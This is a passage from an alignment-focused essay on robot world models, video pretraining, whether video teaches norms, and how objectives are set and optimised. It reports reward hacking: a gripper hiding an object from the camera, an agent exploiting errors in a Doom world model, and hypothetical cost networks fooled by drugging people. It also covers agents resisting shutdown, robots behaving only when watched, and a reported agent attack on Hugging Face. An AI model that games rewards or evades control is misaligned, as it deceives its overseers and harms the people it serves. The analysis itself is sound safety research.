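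Latent actions seem better at capturing where a hand goes than how it grasps an object. In another comparison, a LAPA model pretrained on robot video reached the object in 83% of pick-and-place trials, compared with 67% for OpenVLA, but it often closed the gripper too early and did worse overall. Some of LAPA's latent actions for human video also represented camera movements.

Later work broadly supports the idea. Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling*, report that their version beat models pretrained on real robot actions. *What Matters for Latent Actions in Robot Learning* (2026) also finds benefits on real robots, although LAPO, which predates LAPA, remains a strong baseline. *ReLAP* (2026) suggests that pretraining on video without action labels can help even if the finished robot doesn't use latent actions.

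DreamZero offers a more direct test because it can learn from human video without real or inferred actions. Ye and colleagues recorded people doing nine tasks absent from the robot's training data, with eight demonstrations of each and 12 minutes of footage in total. They continued training the model on an equal mix of this footage and the original robot data, training it only to predict video on the human footage. Average progress on the nine tasks rose from 38.3% to 54.3%. Twenty minutes of video from another two-armed robot raised it to 55.4%.

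These results are exciting but shaky. The standard errors are 7.6 points for the original model and 10.4 for the one trained on human video, so a gap of 16 points could easily be chance. The original model also seems to have been scored before the extra training, some of which used more robot data. And the people in the footage were demonstrating the same tasks the robot then attempted, which is very different from learning by watching ordinary life.

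Physical Intelligence found larger gains on some tasks, but gave its model more help. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) used head and wrist cameras to record 14 hours of people at work. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted the movement into the format of robot actions, and annotators described each step in words. The team then fine-tuned π0.5 on a mix of human and robot data. Each test involved a home, objects or a rule that only the human data covered.

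| Task | What only the human data showed | Robot data only | With human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack | The home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | The home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | The objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |

In the egg task, the robot data showed how to put eggs into cartons but not which egg should go where, and the robot placed them more or less at random. After training on the human recordings, it mostly followed the rule people had used. So a robot can copy conventions from people as well as movements.

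The model learned this from pixels together with hand tracking, which supplied the movements, and annotations, which named the steps. The tracking software couldn't measure how far a person's hand was open, so the model learned only from robot data when to close its gripper.

Kareer and colleagues also found that human data helped only after the model had trained on robot data that was varied enough. With little or no robot pretraining, the model represented human and robot scenes quite separately, and the two representations began to overlap as the robot data became more varied. This casts some doubt on the knowledge-first order, because the model seems to need a lot of experience acting before it can learn much from watching people act.

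*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) identifies a similar weakness in video models. A model can predict much of the rest of a clip by copying the kitchen it has already seen, without representing pouring in a form that applies to other kitchens or other kinds of hand. The researchers tested whether a simple statistical model trained to read motion from a network's activations for two kinds of body could also read it for a third. On robot footage, the correlation with the real motion was almost zero (0.01) for the original video model.

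Park and colleagues' method, WATCH, trains on pairs of people doing the same task in different places. The model receives one person's video and movements and must predict the other's, so the scenery no longer helps. The correlation rose to 0.24, which is still weak. After robot training, success on one benchmark rose from 40.9% to 68.3% for a version of Cosmos Policy. Like Physical Intelligence, they used the people's measured movements as well as the video.

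### Imitators and planners

One test of Byrnes's property is whether more footage of people doing something makes a system more likely to do it, with no change to its reward or goal. The answer is clearly yes for text and tentatively yes for joint video-action models. Ye and colleagues trained DreamZero on human footage without action labels, and its behaviour apparently changed, because it learned to predict different clips and its actions tend to match the clips it predicts.

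More footage affects a planner only by changing how accurately it predicts outcomes. Training V-JEPA 2 on videos of a thousand people pouring tea slowly might help it predict splashes better, but it would pour slowly only if doing so better met its goal.

Joint models therefore restore only part of the imitation property. DreamZero's training on 500 hours of robot recordings changes what it learned from web video, so it largely copies the people who operated the robots. Its actions also may not depend on the clip it predicts, so the clips could change without the actions changing as much. VLAs also imitate mostly robot operators. Generalist's GEN models may come closest to the language case, since they pretrain on the recorded movements of people at work, and those movements need no translation until the model is used on a particular robot.

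Planners can also involve imitation. In DreamDojo's fruit-packing test, the planner chose among movements proposed by robot policies. If such policies have learned by copying people, every option starts out fairly human-like, and the planner only picks the best. A planner could also follow a series of pictures from a video generator instead of one final picture, which would reintroduce much of how a person does the job. The influence of imitation depends on where the candidate movements come from, and a pure search over motor commands gets nothing from human habits.

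This affects how reassuring good behaviour is. If a joint model pours carefully, it has most likely copied careful people, who don't usually have a hidden plan. A planner pours carefully because its objective happens to favour care, and it may stop when the objective no longer does.

### What copied motions leave out

Text contains many examples of restraint that a model can copy directly. People refuse, apologise, ask permission and explain why they left something alone. On video, restraint is often hard to see. For example, someone clearing a table might reach past a half-full mug to pick up a plate.

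A model can, at least in principle, learn some restraint by copying how people move. If people in kitchen videos usually leave half-full mugs where they are, the model's most probable clip leaves the mug there too, and a robot that follows the clip won't touch it. Some kinds of care are part of the movement itself, such as setting a glass down gently or keeping a knife pointed away from a child.

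But robot builders tend to remove inaction from the data. Minecraft players did nothing in 35% of frames, and early versions of VPT's policy often did nothing for more than 95% of the time. Baker and colleagues dropped the idle frames, and the agent crafted more of everything. Ye and colleagues also filter out idle actions. This is sensible because most pauses only mean that the person has stepped away, but it also removes the moments when a person waits to see whether the owner of a mug of tea is coming back. A person reaching past someone else's mug would stay in the data, since their hand is still moving.

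The choice of footage also matters. Kareer and colleagues asked people to repeat set tasks with their hands in view. This is a good way to record skill, but it will rarely capture someone deciding not to do something. Imitation also copies behaviour indiscriminately. VPT's agent hunted animals and emptied village chests because players do. That is harmless in Minecraft, but its builders warn that later versions could copy inappropriate behaviour, as other models trained on internet data have.

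The bigger difficulty is that people usually hold back for a reason, and the reason may not be visible in the video. A robot could learn to sort eggs by colour because the colours are visible. But whether someone has finished their tea may depend on what they said, or on whether they left to answer the door a minute ago, and DreamZero's visual memory covers about six seconds. It might learn to leave half-full mugs alone in general, which would often be right, but it could then fail to clear a mug long after its owner had left for work.

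None of these studies tests restraint, though it wouldn't be hard to do. Researchers could train two copies of a joint model on the same robot data, then add footage of people leaving unfinished drinks to one and footage of people clearing them away to the other. If the robots then treated the mug differently under the same instruction, one would have learned restraint by watching. A harder version would show people leaving the mug only when its owner is coming back, and test whether the robot also leaves it only then.

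## Does learning from video teach a model what people want?

A robot needs three kinds of knowledge to leave a mug on the table only when its owner is coming back. It needs to know how objects behave (physics), such as where tea runs when a mug tips over. It needs to know what people are doing and why (intentions), such as that the owner has gone to answer the door and means to finish the tea. It also needs to know what people approve of or forbid (norms), such as that most people disapprove of throwing away a drink somebody still wants.

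The optimistic argument about alignment depends on the model learning norms as well as how to predict people. A good pickpocket understands how a wallet slides out of a pocket and where its owner is looking, and this only makes the theft easier. A robot could likewise predict its owner's movements and use the predictions to clear the table faster. Later training might aim a model at what people want, as Wentworth hopes, or just at refusing certain kinds of action. Either would be much easier if the model already represented the difference between welcome and unwelcome behavior.

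Text often states that difference outright, in rules, complaints and advice columns. People also write about things that should never happen, such as putting a soft toy on a hot stove. A camera can only record somebody doing it or, far more often, a stove with no toy on it. Footage of the stove without a toy looks the same whether people forbid toys on stoves or have never thought of putting one there.

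### Rolling balls and swinging lamps

Physics is the easiest of the three to test, because a simulator can supply the right answer. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, trained video generators from scratch so that web data could not affect the result. The clips showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling in an arc. Each model received the first three frames and generated the rest, and software measured how fast the balls moved.

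The models were almost perfect for balls whose size and speed were within the range of the training clips. A 310-million-parameter model trained on 3 million clips of steady motion had an average speed error of 0.012, close to the measuring software's own error of 0.010. For balls outside that range, the error was 0.427, and neither more clips nor larger models reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to copy the most similar training example instead of applying a rule. After training on fast balls that moved left or right, a model might make a slow ball reverse direction partway through the clip. The models matched examples by colour first, then size, speed and shape, so a model that had seen red balls and blue squares might turn a red square into a ball.

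Results were much better for new combinations of familiar objects. In a test with falling jars, bars and balls, the share of implausible clips fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 6 combinations to 60. This is encouraging for household robots, which will encounter new arrangements of ordinary objects more often than a plate moving at an unprecedented speed.

In a newer experiment, *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six pretrained video generators, including versions of Wan and Cosmos, on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The models received a description of how the ceiling moved and generated the lamp's motion. Their only training objective was the usual flow-matching loss, which contains no equation of motion.

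One of the tests concerns an effect that most people never notice. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one. If $\theta_0$ is the angle of release in radians and $T_n$ is the period of a very small swing, the period is

$$T(\theta_0) = T_n\left(1 + \frac{\theta_0^2}{16} + \cdots\right)$$

A pendulum's period is about 7% longer at 60° than at 10°. The researchers released the lamp from rest with no earthquake, so that the model had to produce the timing itself. Given two seconds of earlier motion, five of the six models lengthened the period at wider angles roughly as a real pendulum does. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement in the training clips, so the models had learned a regularity that contributed very little to their loss.

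Whether the models used it depended on what they were shown. From a single frame, only Wan reproduced the effect, and with only three of four random seeds. Hunyuan, another of the models, generated a lamp that hung motionless at 60° as if there were no gravity. Yet by one measure of appearance, Hunyuan's clips were closer to the truth than Wan's, which is a good reason not to judge a model's physics by how real its video looks.

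This result is better than Kang and colleagues' and extended to unfamiliar earthquakes, objects and rod lengths. But it mainly shows what a video model can learn from clean simulated clips. Before tuning, none of the six models produced a normal swing in any of 60 test cases. That doesn't prove they had learned nothing from web video, because in four of them the inputs describing the ceiling's motion had no effect until tuning began. In further tests with a rocking block, the models were also worse at brief impacts, which break most glasses, than at sustained motion.

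The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that current video generators capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but don't enforce physical laws. That seems right, but it may not matter much for a robot, because developers can see when a glass falls the wrong way and collect more data on falling glasses.

### Two people in a three-second clip

Intentions are harder to score, so researchers compare models with people's judgements. *Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) used 250 three-second clips of people in everyday situations. At least ten raters had judged each clip on questions such as how far apart the people in it were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating or acting together, and how pleasant and intense the scene was.

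The researchers tested 348 image models, 8 video models and about 25 language models. For each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicted the human ratings of 200 clips from the model's internal activations, then tested the formula on the other 50. They paid people online to write at least five captions per clip for the language models, which can't process video.

An image model gave the best predictions of physical layout, such as the distance between people, while a language model gave the best predictions on every question about actions, social contact or mood. On average, language models clearly beat video models at predicting whether people were acting together and ratings of intensity, but not at predicting communication or pleasantness. Video models matched activity in some of the brain areas that respond to moving bodies better than language models did, but no type of model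 matched both brain activity and people's ratings.

This comparison favors the language models because a person had already done the hardest part of the task by watching each clip and writing down "the actions and interactions". Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues* also points out that the models were mostly open and some were several years old. The safest reading is that a one-sentence human description preserves more of what people notice about a social scene than those video models could extract from the pixels.

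Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, repeated the comparison with newer models, including V-JEPA 2, which learned from video without captions. They asked 245 people to watch three clips at a time, focus on what the people in them were doing, and pick the odd one out. From 49,484 answers, they worked out how similar people found each pair of clips, then checked whether each model's activations showed the same pattern of similarity.

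The table gives the share of the variation in human judgements that each model explained. Because people disagree with each other, even a perfect model could explain only about 0.213 of that variation.

| Model | As pretrained | After tuning on human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Best language model, using captions | 0.134 | Not tuned |
| X3D-M, the best pretrained video model | 0.124 | Not tuned |
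| V-JEPA 2 | 0.086 | 0.172 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, a smaller version | 0.058 | 0.165 |

X3D-M nearly matched the captions, but it is an older kind of network that learns from labelled actions. The two V-JEPA models, which only predict video, did clearly worse. Two vision-language models also fell short of the captions, so adding language to a vision model isn't always enough to match them.

The last column is the surprising part. Garcia and Isik changed less than 2% of each model's parameters, using the odd-one-out answers for 200 clips. If people judged clips $i$ and $j$ to be alike and clip $k$ to be the odd one out, training reduced

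$$\max\{0,\; d(i,j) - d(i,k) + 0.2\}$$

where $d$ is the distance between two clips in the model's representation. This pulls similar clips together until they are closer than the odd one by a margin of 0.2. A second term matched the whole pattern of similarities. On 50 clips that the tuning hadn't included, both V-JEPA models then beat the captions.

Garcia and Isik conclude that social perception was latent in the video models and needed only a little supervision to become usable. Although the tens of thousands of human answers used in tuning may have taught the models something new, most of the relevant information was probably there already. The tuning used only ordinary clips of people, yet the tuned V-JEPA 2.1 also improved from 55% to 81% at classifying interactions between plain geometric shapes, which have no faces or bodies. People agree with one another about 83% of the time on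 that task.

In that case, video pretraining leaves a model in roughly the position Wentworth worried about. The network represents much of what people see in each other's behaviour, but nothing marks it as important until people supply judgements that pick it out. *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) suggests a more specific gap, because people rely on the three-dimensional positions of bodies and most vision networks represent these poorly.

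Neither study measures whether a model has learned norms. The closest measure is a rating of how pleasant a scene looks, which can conflict with whether the behavior in it is right. A clip of two friends cheerfully stealing a bicycle looks pleasant even though theft is wrong, and a clip of a nurse giving a crying child an injection looks unpleasant even though the nurse is helping.

### The ASIMOV questions

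*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar et al., 2025) introduced ASIMOV, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests common-sense norms of physical safety that nobody could list in full. For example, a robot shouldn't serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy or point a knife at a person.

Most of the picture questions began with a frame from a video of an ordinary home or office. A vision-language model proposed a dangerous addition, such as a small child beside the robot, and an image generator added it to the frame. The vision-language model then wrote several situations based on the new picture, each with good and bad instructions, and people voted on which instructions were undesirable. Other questions came from American hospitals' injury reports, which a model rewrote as short stories, or from ethical dilemmas and science fiction.

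| Part of the benchmark | Form | Instructions to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Edited scenes of homes and offices | Picture and text | 1,311 |
| Handmade questions that need the picture | Picture and text | 159 |
| Injury reports | Text | 319 |
| Dilemmas and science fiction | Text | 484 |

Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched people's 83.6% of the time overall, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the injury questions, it and GPT-4 Turbo both scored about 90%. Both models are now old, so these figures are best treated as a lower bound on what vision-language models can do.

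The questions mostly test knowledge that comes from language. More than a third have no picture, and Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that many of the rest can be answered without looking at it. For example, following an instruction to grab a chainsaw and swing it around would be dangerous in nearly any room. They wrote the handmade questions to fix this, with instructions like "Place finger under this", but those make up only 7% of the total.

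Even where the picture matters, the model tends to get the facts from it and the norm from text. In a live demonstration, a user asked Gemini to judge an instruction to use the tool on the left on whatever was on the chopping board. The camera showed a knife and a hand. The model identified both and objected, citing a written rule in its prompt against harming living things. It also objected to cutting a banana, because bananas are fragile. Picking up a chainsaw is fine for a demolition robot but alarming for a robot butler, so the verdict on the same picture can depend on the robot's job, which ASIMOV states in text.

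ASIMOV also shows that a model can have this knowledge without acting on it. Gemini's agreement with people fell to 33.6% when it was told to act as a "bad" person whose sense of right and wrong was reversed, though its knowledge presumably had not changed.

Neither ASIMOV nor the two studies of social perception test whether a model that has learned only from video can tell permitted acts from forbidden ones. One could test this by having such a model predict what happens next in two clips. In the first, a man drinks from a mug of tea and then empties it into the sink. In the second, he empties a mug that a woman has put down before turning to the window. If the model predicts that she will object in the second clip and predicts little reaction in the first, it has learned something about whose tea it was. Training a classifier on clips that people have labelled "allowed" and "forbidden"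 would be less informative, because the model would learn some of the norm from the labels.

### What a camera can pick up

There is a reasonable case that video is enough to teach a model what people want, because approval and disapproval are often visible. People smile, flinch, pull a child back from the kerb, or hurry to help someone who has dropped their shopping. A single concept such as "she minds" would help to predict a frown, a raised hand and a snatched-back mug, so a model trained to predict the next few seconds of video would benefit from learning it.

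People's reactions take up few pixels, but the lamp experiment suggests that a small signal doesn't necessarily prevent a model from learning it. The slowing of wide swings was a tiny part of the training signal, and five models learned it anyway. However, that slowing was perfectly consistent, while people's reactions vary with their mood, their upbringing and who else is in the room.

Infants add some support. They respond to social scenes within months of birth, long before they can read or follow an argument, so language can't be necessary for all social understanding. *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding* (2025) finds that a network predicts behaviour better, and from less data, if it first learns which things are animate than if it learns animacy and prediction together. This suggests that concepts about agents help with prediction.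 Infants do more than watch, though, since they want things and people respond to what they do. Models trained on video from cameras worn by infants did fairly well in Garcia and colleagues' study but didn't match human social judgements.

If Wentworth is right that different learners converge on the same concepts, the case would be much stronger. If approval is a compact and useful summary of how people behave, a video model might learn it just as a language model does. Garcia and Isik's tuning results are consistent with this for social perception in general.

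But video may favour the concept "someone here will object" over "people would object if they knew". A camera records people's reactions, and people react mainly to what they notice. When a guest pockets a spoon and nobody sees, the film shows no frown. A model could predict nearly all such footage with the first concept, which is simpler to read from pixels. A robot that aimed only to avoid objections from people present would leave the tea alone while its owner was watching and pour it away once she had gone to the door. Text has the same weakness to a lesser degree, since people do write about crimes that nobody witnessed and say they were wrong.

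Many norms, like the one about unfinished tea, also depend on facts outside the frame. Taking a coat from a hook looks the same whether or not the coat is yours, and its owner may not react until hours after the clip ends. Video also records what people do, which is often not what they approve of. Many drivers speed, so a model that treats common behaviour as acceptable would learn to speed too. Written sources include complaints about speeding as well as descriptions of it.

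How a video model generalises could matter as much as what it is trained on. Kang and colleagues found that video models extended physics to new cases by copying the training examples that looked most similar. If models extend norms the same way, a robot might treat a mug as abandoned because it is the same colour as other abandoned mugs. Nobody has shown this for norms, and newer physics results are more encouraging. Still, a rule that comes with a reason, such as "she hasn't finished it", also applies to glasses, bowls and half-eaten sandwiches, where resemblance to past examples may not be enough.

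Video probably teaches a model a fair amount about what upsets people who are present, but much less about what they would permit. The norms in today's robot systems therefore probably come mainly from text, through a vision-language backbone or a separate model that checks instructions. A planner built on V-JEPA 2 has neither by default.

Most video generators don't settle whether video teaches a model what people want, because they also learned from captions. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) notes that when a generated apple falls, it is unclear whether the model has represented the physics or simply followed the prompt. The same doubt would apply to a generated character who politely leaves the last biscuit. A model that learned from video with sound could pick up many norms, because people tell each other off out loud, explain why, and apologise, but it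 would be learning those norms from spoken language.

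## Who sets the objective, and what happens when it is optimised?

A robot that represented every household norm would still need somebody to tell it what to do. Its owner or builders can give it an instruction in words, a picture of the goal, a reward learned from people's judgements, or a cost function written by engineers. Each method can express most of the request "clear the table without breaking anything", but each leaves out a different part.

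### Four ways to ask for a clear table

| Objective | What the robot receives | What it leaves unspecified |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in words | The sentence, as input to its policy | What counts as "clear" and "breaking" |
| Goal image | A photograph of the bare table, perhaps with whole dishes in the sink | Whatever happens on the way or outside the frame |
| Learned reward | A score from a network trained on people's verdicts on earlier attempts | Damage the raters couldn't see, and situations they never rated |
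| Built-in cost | Numbers for objects left on the table and for likely breakages | Any harm that has no number of its own |

The instruction depends most on what the robot already knows. People understand without thinking that "anything" doesn't include an eggshell, and that crushing an empty cereal box is fine. A policy that contains a language model may represent this too, but the VLAs that Jiang and colleagues tested often ignored even the name of the object. A policy trained by imitation will also be only about as careful as the operators it imitated.

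When the goal is given as a photograph, the robot can knock a vase off a shelf behind the camera and still match the goal perfectly. Intermediate pictures, like those V-JEPA 2 needed, limit the routes the robot can take but don't show what must not happen along the way.

Engineers who build in costs must choose exact numbers, though most people couldn't say how much they want a breakage to count. Suppose each object left on the table costs 1 and each breakage costs 10. Moving a glass then lowers the expected cost whenever the chance of breaking it is below 10%, which is a fairly high risk to accept in a kitchen. If the engineers raise the cost of a breakage to 10,000, the robot leaves the glass alone unless it is at least 99.99% sure of moving it safely, and it may clear nothing.

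The request doesn't mention the half-full mug of tea, and pouring tea down the sink breaks nothing.

### LeCun's built-in costs

Yann LeCun, whose ideas led to V-JEPA 2, is the best-known advocate of built-in costs. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes an agent whose world model learns by self-supervised prediction. A cost module scores the present state of the world and the states that the model predicts. One part, the intrinsic cost, is a fixed function that measures the agent's immediate discomfort. The other, the critic, is a trainable network that predicts future intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for a battery that will be flat in an hour without simulating the whole hour.

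LeCun suggests that a robot's intrinsic cost could rise when something pushes too hard on its limbs or when it perceives people in pain, and fall when people praise it or seem happy. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* adds that violating hard-coded rules could also raise the cost. Training can't change the intrinsic cost. LeCun considers this restriction necessary to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

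In his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models*, LeCun complained that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear the dinner table, which any ten-year-old can do without practice. His agent would do it by planning with a world model, as V-JEPA 2 does. A task cost measures how far the final predicted state is from a clear table, while guardrail costs penalise anything unsafe along the way. The agent searches for the sequence of movements with the lowest total. As a formula, his diagram amounts to

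$$a^*_{0:T-1} = \arg\min_{a_{0:T-1}} \Big[ C_{\text{task}}(s_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_j G_j(s_t) \Big], \qquad s_{t+1} = P(s_t, a_t)$$

where $P$ is the world model, $s_t$ is a predicted state and each $G_j$ is a guardrail. One guardrail might rise steeply when a glass hits something hard. This expresses "without breaking anything" better than a photograph does, since it covers the whole route. LeCun also wants planning at several levels. An agent travelling from his New York office to Paris would first decide to get to the airport and then work out how to find a taxi, with guardrails at each level.

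LeCun (2024) was already promising agents that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". There is a reasonable case for this. Fine-tuning gives a model tendencies, which an unusual prompt may upset, whereas this agent checks every plan against the same costs, and engineers can settle on those costs before the robot moves. In ordinary reinforcement learning, as LeCun's paper notes, the reward comes from the environment and is an unknown function. (A forum post, *LeCun says making a utility function is intractable*, takes that remark as an admission that nobody can write such a function, but LeCun was describing the usual method and not his own.)

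LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion to build systems of this kind, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (1 October 2026) reports his view of recent incidents with rogue AI agents, including the July attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky sandboxes, the enclosures meant to contain the agents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He made a similar case in Seoul on 12 October, saying that better architecture and safety engineering can control such risks, according to *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

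He is probably right that better sandboxes would have prevented much of the damage, but a household robot has to work outside a sandbox. This is also the kind of agent that critics of built-in costs worry about, one that achieves its objective by means nobody thought to rule out.

Built-in costs look a lot like evolved drives, and LeCun compares the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in fear. But infants need hunger before they know anything about food, whereas engineers can train a world model first, find out what it represents, and then attach a cost to those representations. The agent's drive could then be fixed even though its knowledge came first. This works only if the representations don't change. If the world model keeps learning, a fixed cost may gradually come to measure something else. Freezing the encoder, as V-JEPA 2 does, avoids the problem but also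 stops the encoder from learning anything new.

### The missing code for kindness

Steven Byrnes shares many of LeCun's expectations about how future AI will work, but in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he argues that nobody knows how to code the intrinsic cost so that an agent will care about people or accept their control.

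Some of LeCun's suggested drives would make an agent harder to control. An agent that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to make sure people can't stop it from recharging. Byrnes thinks most goals have this effect, including useful ones such as designing a better solar cell, because an agent can rarely achieve a goal after somebody switches it off. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can’t fetch the coffee when you’re dead". So removing hunger and pain from the list of drives doesn't solve the problem.

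LeCun's paper offers only a few phrases about kindness, so Byrnes had to guess at an implementation:

1. Film whatever the robot does in some early tests.
2. Pay people to rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether people nearby are feeling joy, whether someone is praising the robot, and whether anyone is in pain.
3. Combine the ratings into one score, with pain counting against it.
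4. Train a network to predict the score from any frame, freeze it, and make it part of the intrinsic cost.

A robot could get a very high score by strapping people into beds and giving them heroin until they thanked it. Byrnes argues that nothing in the design gives a strong reason to expect otherwise, though he doesn't claim that the robot would necessarily do this. In another of his examples, the agent finds that films of happy people also raise the score, starts editing its own films, and discovers odd textures that raise the score even further.

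The critic has the same weakness. It learns from situations the agent has experienced, but has to judge plans that may be unlike any of them. If it wrongly gives an unfamiliar plan a very low cost, the search will tend to pick that plan, because the search minimises cost. Ordinary errors in a network are scattered and mostly do little harm, but a search concentrates on those that make a plan look better than it is.

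The heroin example is a little dated, because a current vision-language model would recognise that drugging people is wrong, and engineers could use one in place of Byrnes's simple network. This would bring knowledge from text into the cost function, as optimists about pretraining would want. The problem with search would remain, because a vision-language model also makes mistakes on unfamiliar inputs.

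Roman Leventov replied in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023; H-JEPA is another name for LeCun's architecture). He proposes an "Altruism Controller", a module that tracks how much of each plan's score comes from concern for people and how much from things like power and resources. Saving energy might normally decide how a robot moves its arm, but the robot's plan for the day should depend mostly on whether people will be happy at the end of it. When a day's plan looks unusually selfish for the circumstances, the module makes the agent plan again at a higher level.

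To address the critic's mistakes, Leventov suggests extra modules that check whether a plan shows sound ethics, scientific reasoning, psychology and so on. He acknowledges that the controller could fail, that the robot could tamper with it, and that people disagree about ethics. He also isn't sure that a network can learn such disciplines from examples, but points out that human feedback for language models comes with no proof of safety either. A commenter replied that even if everyone agreed with one person's idea of good ethics, they still wouldn't know what code to write.

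Leventov's controller would help only if the parts it compares are accurate. If the kindness score is wrong about heroin, the controller will see a very altruistic plan. His reply describes a useful alarm, but leaves Byrnes's main question open. (Leventov later proposed training such an agent on the outputs of a language model that acts as an example to it, which again looks to text for the missing norms.)

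### π∗0.6 practises making coffee

LeCun's lecture advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan's outcome differs from the prediction. Physical Intelligence takes the opposite approach in *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), which calls reinforcement learning perhaps the most direct route to robots good enough for practical use. Its model starts as a VLA with a backbone from Google's Gemma 3, and learns from demonstrations before it practises.

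In practice, the robot attempts a job such as making an espresso, and people judge each attempt on several measures of quality, which the company combines into one label, success or failure. An operator may also take over to correct a serious mistake. The reward at each time step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

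where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large constant. A second network, the value function $V$, learns to predict the total reward still to come. For an attempt that is going well, this is minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action compares what happened over the next $N$ steps with that forecast:

$$A(o_t, a_t) = \sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1} r_k + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

Suppose the value function predicts 500 more steps, and ten steps later predicts 470. The advantage is $-10 - 470 + 500 = 20$, because the robot made thirty steps' worth of progress in ten.

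Amin and colleagues then add a few words to the policy's input to label each action's advantage as positive (above a threshold for the task) or negative, and train the policy to imitate all the recordings, good and bad. They always label human corrections as positive. When the robot is working, they give the policy the positive label. π0.7's quality labels, described earlier, work similarly.

On the hardest jobs, espresso and varied laundry, this practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The success rate passed 90% on every job except varied laundry. The robot made coffee for 13 hours straight and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for over two hours without interruption. Two older ways of learning from reward did much worse with the same data.

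The earlier policy often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, so in another test Amin and colleagues counted only a centred, upward-facing collar as a success. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is the paper's most encouraging result for alignment, since it shows that a modest amount of feedback can remove an unwanted behaviour from a pretrained robot.

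It worked because the raters could see the collar. The reward depends only on a person's verdict and the time taken. Spilling the coffee counted as a failure, so the reward discouraged it. If the raters of a table-clearing robot didn't check for chipped plates, the reward for speed would favour putting plates down harder. Raters can also mistake failure for success. In OpenAI's 2017 experiments with human feedback, a simulated gripper learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

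How far the robot goes in such a direction depends on how hard its builders optimise. Leaving out the instruction, Amin and colleagues write the improved policy as

$$\hat\pi(a \mid o) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o) \left( \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid I, o)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid o)} \right)^{\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the recordings, $I$ means that the advantage was positive, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Imagine that 20% of the recordings show a glass dropped the last few centimetres, which is quicker than setting it down, and that drops make up 40% of the actions marked positive. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy drops the glass 40% of the time. With $\beta = 2$ it is 64%, and with $\beta = 4$ about 93%. Amin and colleagues normally use 1, and warn that high values can make the robot's behaviour aggressive.

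Starting from imitation also protects a robot, because under their formula an action that never appears in the recordings has zero probability whatever $\beta$ is. A real network only approximates this, but the method mostly chooses among actions that people or earlier policies have already taken. Byrnes's planner searches freely for low costs, so it isn't limited to those actions.

### Cheating in a dream

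Practice on real robots is slow, so many groups want to move it into learned simulators. There, an agent can exploit errors in the simulator as well as errors in the reward. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber demonstrated this in their 2018 paper on world models, with an agent that had to dodge fireballs in a version of the video game Doom. A world model first learned to predict the game from 10,000 rounds of random play. A small controller then practised surviving for as many steps as possible entirely inside the model, which the researchers called a dream.

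The controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters in the world model's simulation of the game from firing properly. When a fireball began to form, the controller could move to make it vanish. These tricks did not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought they were easier to find because the controller could read the world model's internal state, a little like a player with access to the game's memory.

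To fix this, they made the dream less predictable. The model gives probabilities for what comes next, and a setting called the temperature controls how random each draw is. At low temperatures, the monsters in the dream hardly fired.

| Temperature | Average steps survived in the dream | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
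| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

An agent that moved at random survived for about 210 steps in the real game, so the agent with the best dream score had learned nothing useful. Making the dream harder by varying its predictions helped up to a point, since tricks that depended on one exact prediction then failed. Training the world model on the game before giving the agent an objective didn't prevent the cheating. Dreamer 4 gives more protection by penalising the agent for moving away from a policy that imitates human play, which seldom includes movements that work only in a dream.

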